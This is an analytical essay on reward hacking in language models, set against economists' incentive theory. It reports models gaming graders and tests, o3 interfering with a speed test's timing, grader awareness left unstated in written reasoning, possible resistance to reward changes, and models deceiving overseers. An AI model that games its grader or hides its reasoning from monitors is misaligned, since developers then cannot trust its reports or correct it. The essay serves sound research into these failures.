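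Training keeps whatever scores highest, but it doesn't have to produce a system that pursues the score. Turner argued that the same selection favours pursuing anything that accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but didn't produce animals that care mainly about doing so. This argument doesn't establish how often training produces systems that pursue the score.

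A reward can distort a model's behaviour even if the model isn't trying to earn it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three tasks. When the grades the models gave themselves set their rewards, the grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially in summarising, where quality is hard to judge. This happens because training reinforces any attempt that includes a high grade. When the grades didn't affect the reward, they were less inflated, but some overconfidence remained.

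Turner originally argued that a system would learn to value other things before it knew enough about rewards to pursue them. This argument worked better for robots than for language models. He withdrew it in a later reply to critics, because a language model has read about rewards and AI training before RL begins. This means RL can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start.

Turner kept his main claim by separating two kinds of behaviour that people call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to do well on a task, such as storing the answers to the tests. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. He considers almost all observed cases specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards changing its own reward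 function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. When o3 interfered with the timing of METR's speed test, it altered the measurement, but it may have done so only as another way to pass. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems seek reward. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously. He would be proved wrong only if a system chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward in more than 70% of cases, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

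The reason a model pads its answers matters to its developer mainly when something changes, such as the grader. A model that pads out of habit will keep doing so under a new grader until training removes the habit. One that does it for a higher score may stop as soon as it predicts that the new grader penalizes padding, and start again when it predicts that the old grader hasn't been fixed.

When the grader rewards the right thing, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal, so the two are hard to tell apart. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to distinguish them by training models on synthetic documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model's behaviour follows the new beliefs, it is probably pursuing the grader's approval.

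On tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 saved during training reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least some of the actions came without stated reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also cites findings from Anthropic. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had helped it earn reward.

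These results don't meet Turner's stricter test, but they count against a broad reading of his title, because models sometimes act on beliefs about the grader. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both cases.

### The multitask model with a fixed budget

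Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, avoid the question of motive by assuming only, as many economists do, that a model behaves as if it were maximising something.

In their version of the multitask model, an answer has several qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and the grader measures only some of them. The AI model has a fixed budget of effort, in practice computation, to divide among them. Let w be the value of a quality to the developer and r the weight that the grader puts on it. The AI model behaves as if the quality had a weight of

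λr + (1 − λ)w if the grader measures it, and

(1 − λ)w if the grader does not.

λ is the weight on the evaluation signal. When λ is zero, the AI model works toward what the developer wants, and when it is close to one, the model works only on what the grader checks. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each with w = 1. The grader measures only the first, with r = 1, and the output of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The measured quality then has a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one a weight of 1 − λ. At the best split, a little more effort adds the same weighted output to either quality:

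1/(2√e1) = (1 − λ)/(2√e2),

so e2/e1 = (1 − λ)². At λ = 0.5, the unmeasured quality gets a quarter as much effort as the measured one.

| λ | Effort on measured and unmeasured quality | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | None |
| 0.1 | 55%, 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80%, 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99%, 1% | 23% |

The loss grows slowly at first because the first bit of effort on any quality produces the most. Adding the two outputs also keeps the loss small, because a low output on one quality doesn't reduce the value of the other. If the value of an answer were the product of the two outputs' square roots, it would, and an uneven split would do more harm. With a plain product, a 99/1 split would destroy 80% of the value.

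In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers can respond to a piece rate by working more, so a moderate rate can be worth some loss of quality. In Wang and Huang's model, total effort is fixed, so a reward can only move effort from one dimension of quality to another. This assumption leaves out the main purpose of RL, making an AI model more capable. If training raised the output from every unit of effort by 10%, an 80/20 split of effort would still produce about 4% more value than an even split without training.

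### How inevitable is the loss?

Wang and Huang claim to have shown that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and not a correctable bug, but their proof assumes that λ is above zero. They also assume that models respond to evaluation, arguing that alignment training would otherwise be useless. But a response during training doesn't guarantee that λ stays above zero afterwards. A grader that checks only accuracy might train a model that is also clear, if the model learns the two together. Even if λ is positive, the loss may be trivial, as it is at λ = 0.1.

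The proof also assumes that the grader measures some qualities and ignores the others, but a grader can score the result as a whole. In the two-quality example, a grader that scored only the sum of both outputs would weight them equally, so effort would split evenly and no value would be lost for any λ.

This matters most for Wang and Huang's result about tools. They assume that each tool an AI agent can use adds at least one quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another, because the agent must pass information correctly between them. If every pair counts, T tools bring

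T + T(T − 1)/2

qualities. Suppose a developer builds five checks for each tool.

| Tools | Qualities | Checks | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 210 | 100 | 48% |
| 40 | 820 | 200 | 24% |

Coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on checks grows at least as fast as the number of tool pairs. But one test of the outcome can reveal faults in many places. Suppose an agent books a flight, and the test checks that the right passenger holds the right ticket at the agreed price. This will catch mistakes in searching, scheduling and paying, and in the steps between them, but it won't catch an agent that exposed the passenger's card number.

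Wang and Huang reply that a single score controls only one direction in which the answer can improve. In their model, though, the developer's objective is also a single sum, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. The developer must still find an outcome that reflects everything it cares about and that the agent can't fake. The record of cheating on software tests suggests that this is hard, but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

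Two of the paper's practical conclusions also fail in the small example. Wang and Huang divide a quality's effective weight by its true weight to get an index of distortion, and claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. When r and λ are both 0.5, the measured quality has an index of 0.75 and the unmeasured one has 0.5, so the measured quality still takes 69% of the effort, well above its ideal half. Developers could use the index to rank equally valuable qualities, but not to tell whether each gets too much or too little effort.

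They also advise developers to widen measurement and lower λ together, because they think each makes the other more valuable. In the example, however, doing one reduces the benefit of the other. Measuring the second quality as well would remove a 23% loss at λ = 0.9 but only a 0.1% loss at λ = 0.1. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably concentrate on whichever is cheaper.

Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose a good one, which is to give the same model more tools and see whether the qualities nobody measures get worse.

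### Person and model, point by point

In the table, "shown" means the difference follows from experiments or from how developers train models, "argued" means theory or indirect evidence supports it, and "guessed" means it is plausible but untested.

| Point | Person | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and quitting | Can refuse the job or leave | Has no such choice about training | Shown |
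| Fatigue | Bears the strain of extra work | Leaves the developer to pay for extra computing | Argued |
| Unpaid care | Often brings some to the job | Has whatever care training produced | Argued |
| Crowding out | Pay may weaken the wish to work well | Reward may train care away | Guessed |
| Reputation | May work carefully to get more work | Often has no later job to protect | Argued |
| Search for loopholes | Makes few attempts | Makes a great many in training | Shown |
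| Identical copies | Makes partly individual mistakes | Shares its faults with every copy | Argued |
| Lasting change | Can respond when pay changes | Keeps trained behaviour when rewards stop | Shown |
| Rerunning the work | Remembers the first attempt | Can start again from the same state | Shown |
| Inspecting the work | Keeps thoughts private | Leaves records that may be incomplete | Argued |

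An employer with a bad pay scheme eventually has to raise wages or replace the people who leave. Departures can also help the employer, as at Safelite, where piece rates changed who stayed. A model under a bad reward doesn't resign, so developers don't get the warning or the change in workforce that departures bring. A very capable model might resist a change to its reward, but that is speculation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the possibility of people having to "buy out" such a system, much as a firm pays a contractor to accept new terms.

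Fatigue limits how much a worker pads. The developer pays for the computing behind a language model's extra words, but that cost doesn't reduce the model's reward unless the developer subtracts it. Wang and Huang's fixed budget limits how much a model can do in one attempt, but it doesn't discourage padding that earns a high enough score.

### What happens to unpaid care

In Wang and Huang's model, the factor 1 − λ corresponds to unpaid care, the only source of effort on a quality nobody measures. People get such care from upbringing, professional pride, concern for the employer or enjoyment of the work, while a language model gets it from pretraining on human writing and any later training. Both can therefore have such care and lose it, although a language model's care need not involve any feeling.

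A piece rate can make a worker less careful in two ways. In the multitask model, it leaves her attitude to the job unchanged, so her care returns if the employer goes back to a flat wage. In crowding out, the payment itself weakens her wish to do the job well. Someone who used to check her labels out of pride may come to see checking as work the buyer has chosen not to pay for.

The quadratic example from the theory, with its piece rate of 0.6, shows how the two would differ. Suppose the piece rate also lowers from 1 to 0.7 the care the worker would choose if unpaid.

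| Quality effort | Before | During the piece rate | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing efforts only | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| With crowding out | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An employer who saw only the fall in quality during the piece rate couldn't tell the two apart. They would have to restore the flat wage and see whether quality recovered. Heywood and colleagues' interns in Shenzhen stayed on piece rates until the end of the month, so that experiment can't show whether quality would have recovered. The researchers suspected that close supervision, rather than the piece rate, had reduced the interns' motivation.

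The nearest equivalent to the second row for a model is RL that changes its behaviour on tasks it was never rewarded for. In some experiments, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, though this did not happen in every model. Inoculation prompting shows that the instructions given during training can change the result. The idea that this works by the same mechanism as crowding out is a guess. A person may resent being paid for the wrong thing or draw conclusions about what her employer values, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters directly.

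### Reputation and the search for loopholes

A worker may take care to protect her reputation, but a model that starts each conversation without memory of the last has no similar reason to be careful. The company that sells the model does have a reputation to protect, and can partly make up for this by training the model to take care.

Su proposes giving long-lived AI agents a lasting identity, a record of past work, and resources that depend on that record. In a simulation, this cut the rate of gaming from 33.3% to 11.5%. But Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives, so the result can't show that a language model would value its record. Su explicitly makes no claim that the agents have needs or feelings.

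There is stronger evidence for the difference in the search for loopholes, because METR found much more cheating among models than among the people it paid. The people may have been more honest or more worried about being caught, but training also involves many more attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a loophole, a worker who makes 20 attempts has a 2% chance of finding it. A training run with 10,000 attempts is almost certain to find it, and then reinforces the attempt that did.

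Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this danger grows with a system's ability. They set out mathematical conditions under which a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing great harm takes competence. They acknowledge that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign, and find that limiting a system's abilities by the right amount can produce valuable results. Their theorem depends on the agent actually maximising the faulty objective, and Turner's argument gives some reason to doubt that it would.

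### Copies, lasting changes and reruns

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Carlier and Davidson expected this to limit agency rents, because copies are easy to make and could compete with one another for work. But copies also share faults. A hundred copies of a model that learned to prefer long answers will all have that bias, whereas the errors of a hundred labellers who each develop their own shortcuts partly cancel.

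Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, studied when combining the outputs of identical models gives a designer something that one model could not. They proved that this happens only if the combination works in one of three ways, one of which is joining narrow outputs into a broader one. For example, a designer could ask each copy for references on a different topic and merge the lists. Running the same request many times and merging the answers may add nothing that one model could not produce, although it can still average out random mistakes. A buyer who replaces several human reviewers with several copies of one model may therefore get less independent checking than the number of reviews suggests.

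The effects of a reward also last longer in a model. A labeller who rushes on a piece rate can slow down the day her employer switches to hourly pay, unless haste has become a habit, but a trained model's behaviour stays the same until someone trains it again. The models METR evaluated cheated in tests that offered them no reward. *Two notions of a goal* explains that a model with a training cut-off stops learning from rewards once developers release it, while people learn and act at the same time. Developers can, however, go back to a copy of the model saved before the bad reward took effect, which employers can't do with a person.

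Developers can also repeat an experiment from the same starting point. Hong and colleagues had to swap groups of factory workers between rounds, and the workers could remember the earlier round. A developer can train two copies of one model under different rewards and, if a difference persists over enough runs to rule out chance, attribute it to the reward. Wang and Huang see this as an opportunity for economists to test the multitask model under conditions that no workplace can provide. They go too far in calling a model's preferences precisely controllable, because developers choose the reward but have to estimate λ from behaviour.

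Developers can inspect a model less completely than they can rerun it. They can read every word it writes and, to some extent, monitor its internal activity, which no employer can do with a worker. But *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) argues that an agent cannot be fully observed, because its reasoning depends partly on parameters that nobody can readily interpret and on information it has picked up during its work. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes disclose information selectively or deceive their overseers. A developer who read only Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning would have missed the signs of its unspoken grader awareness.
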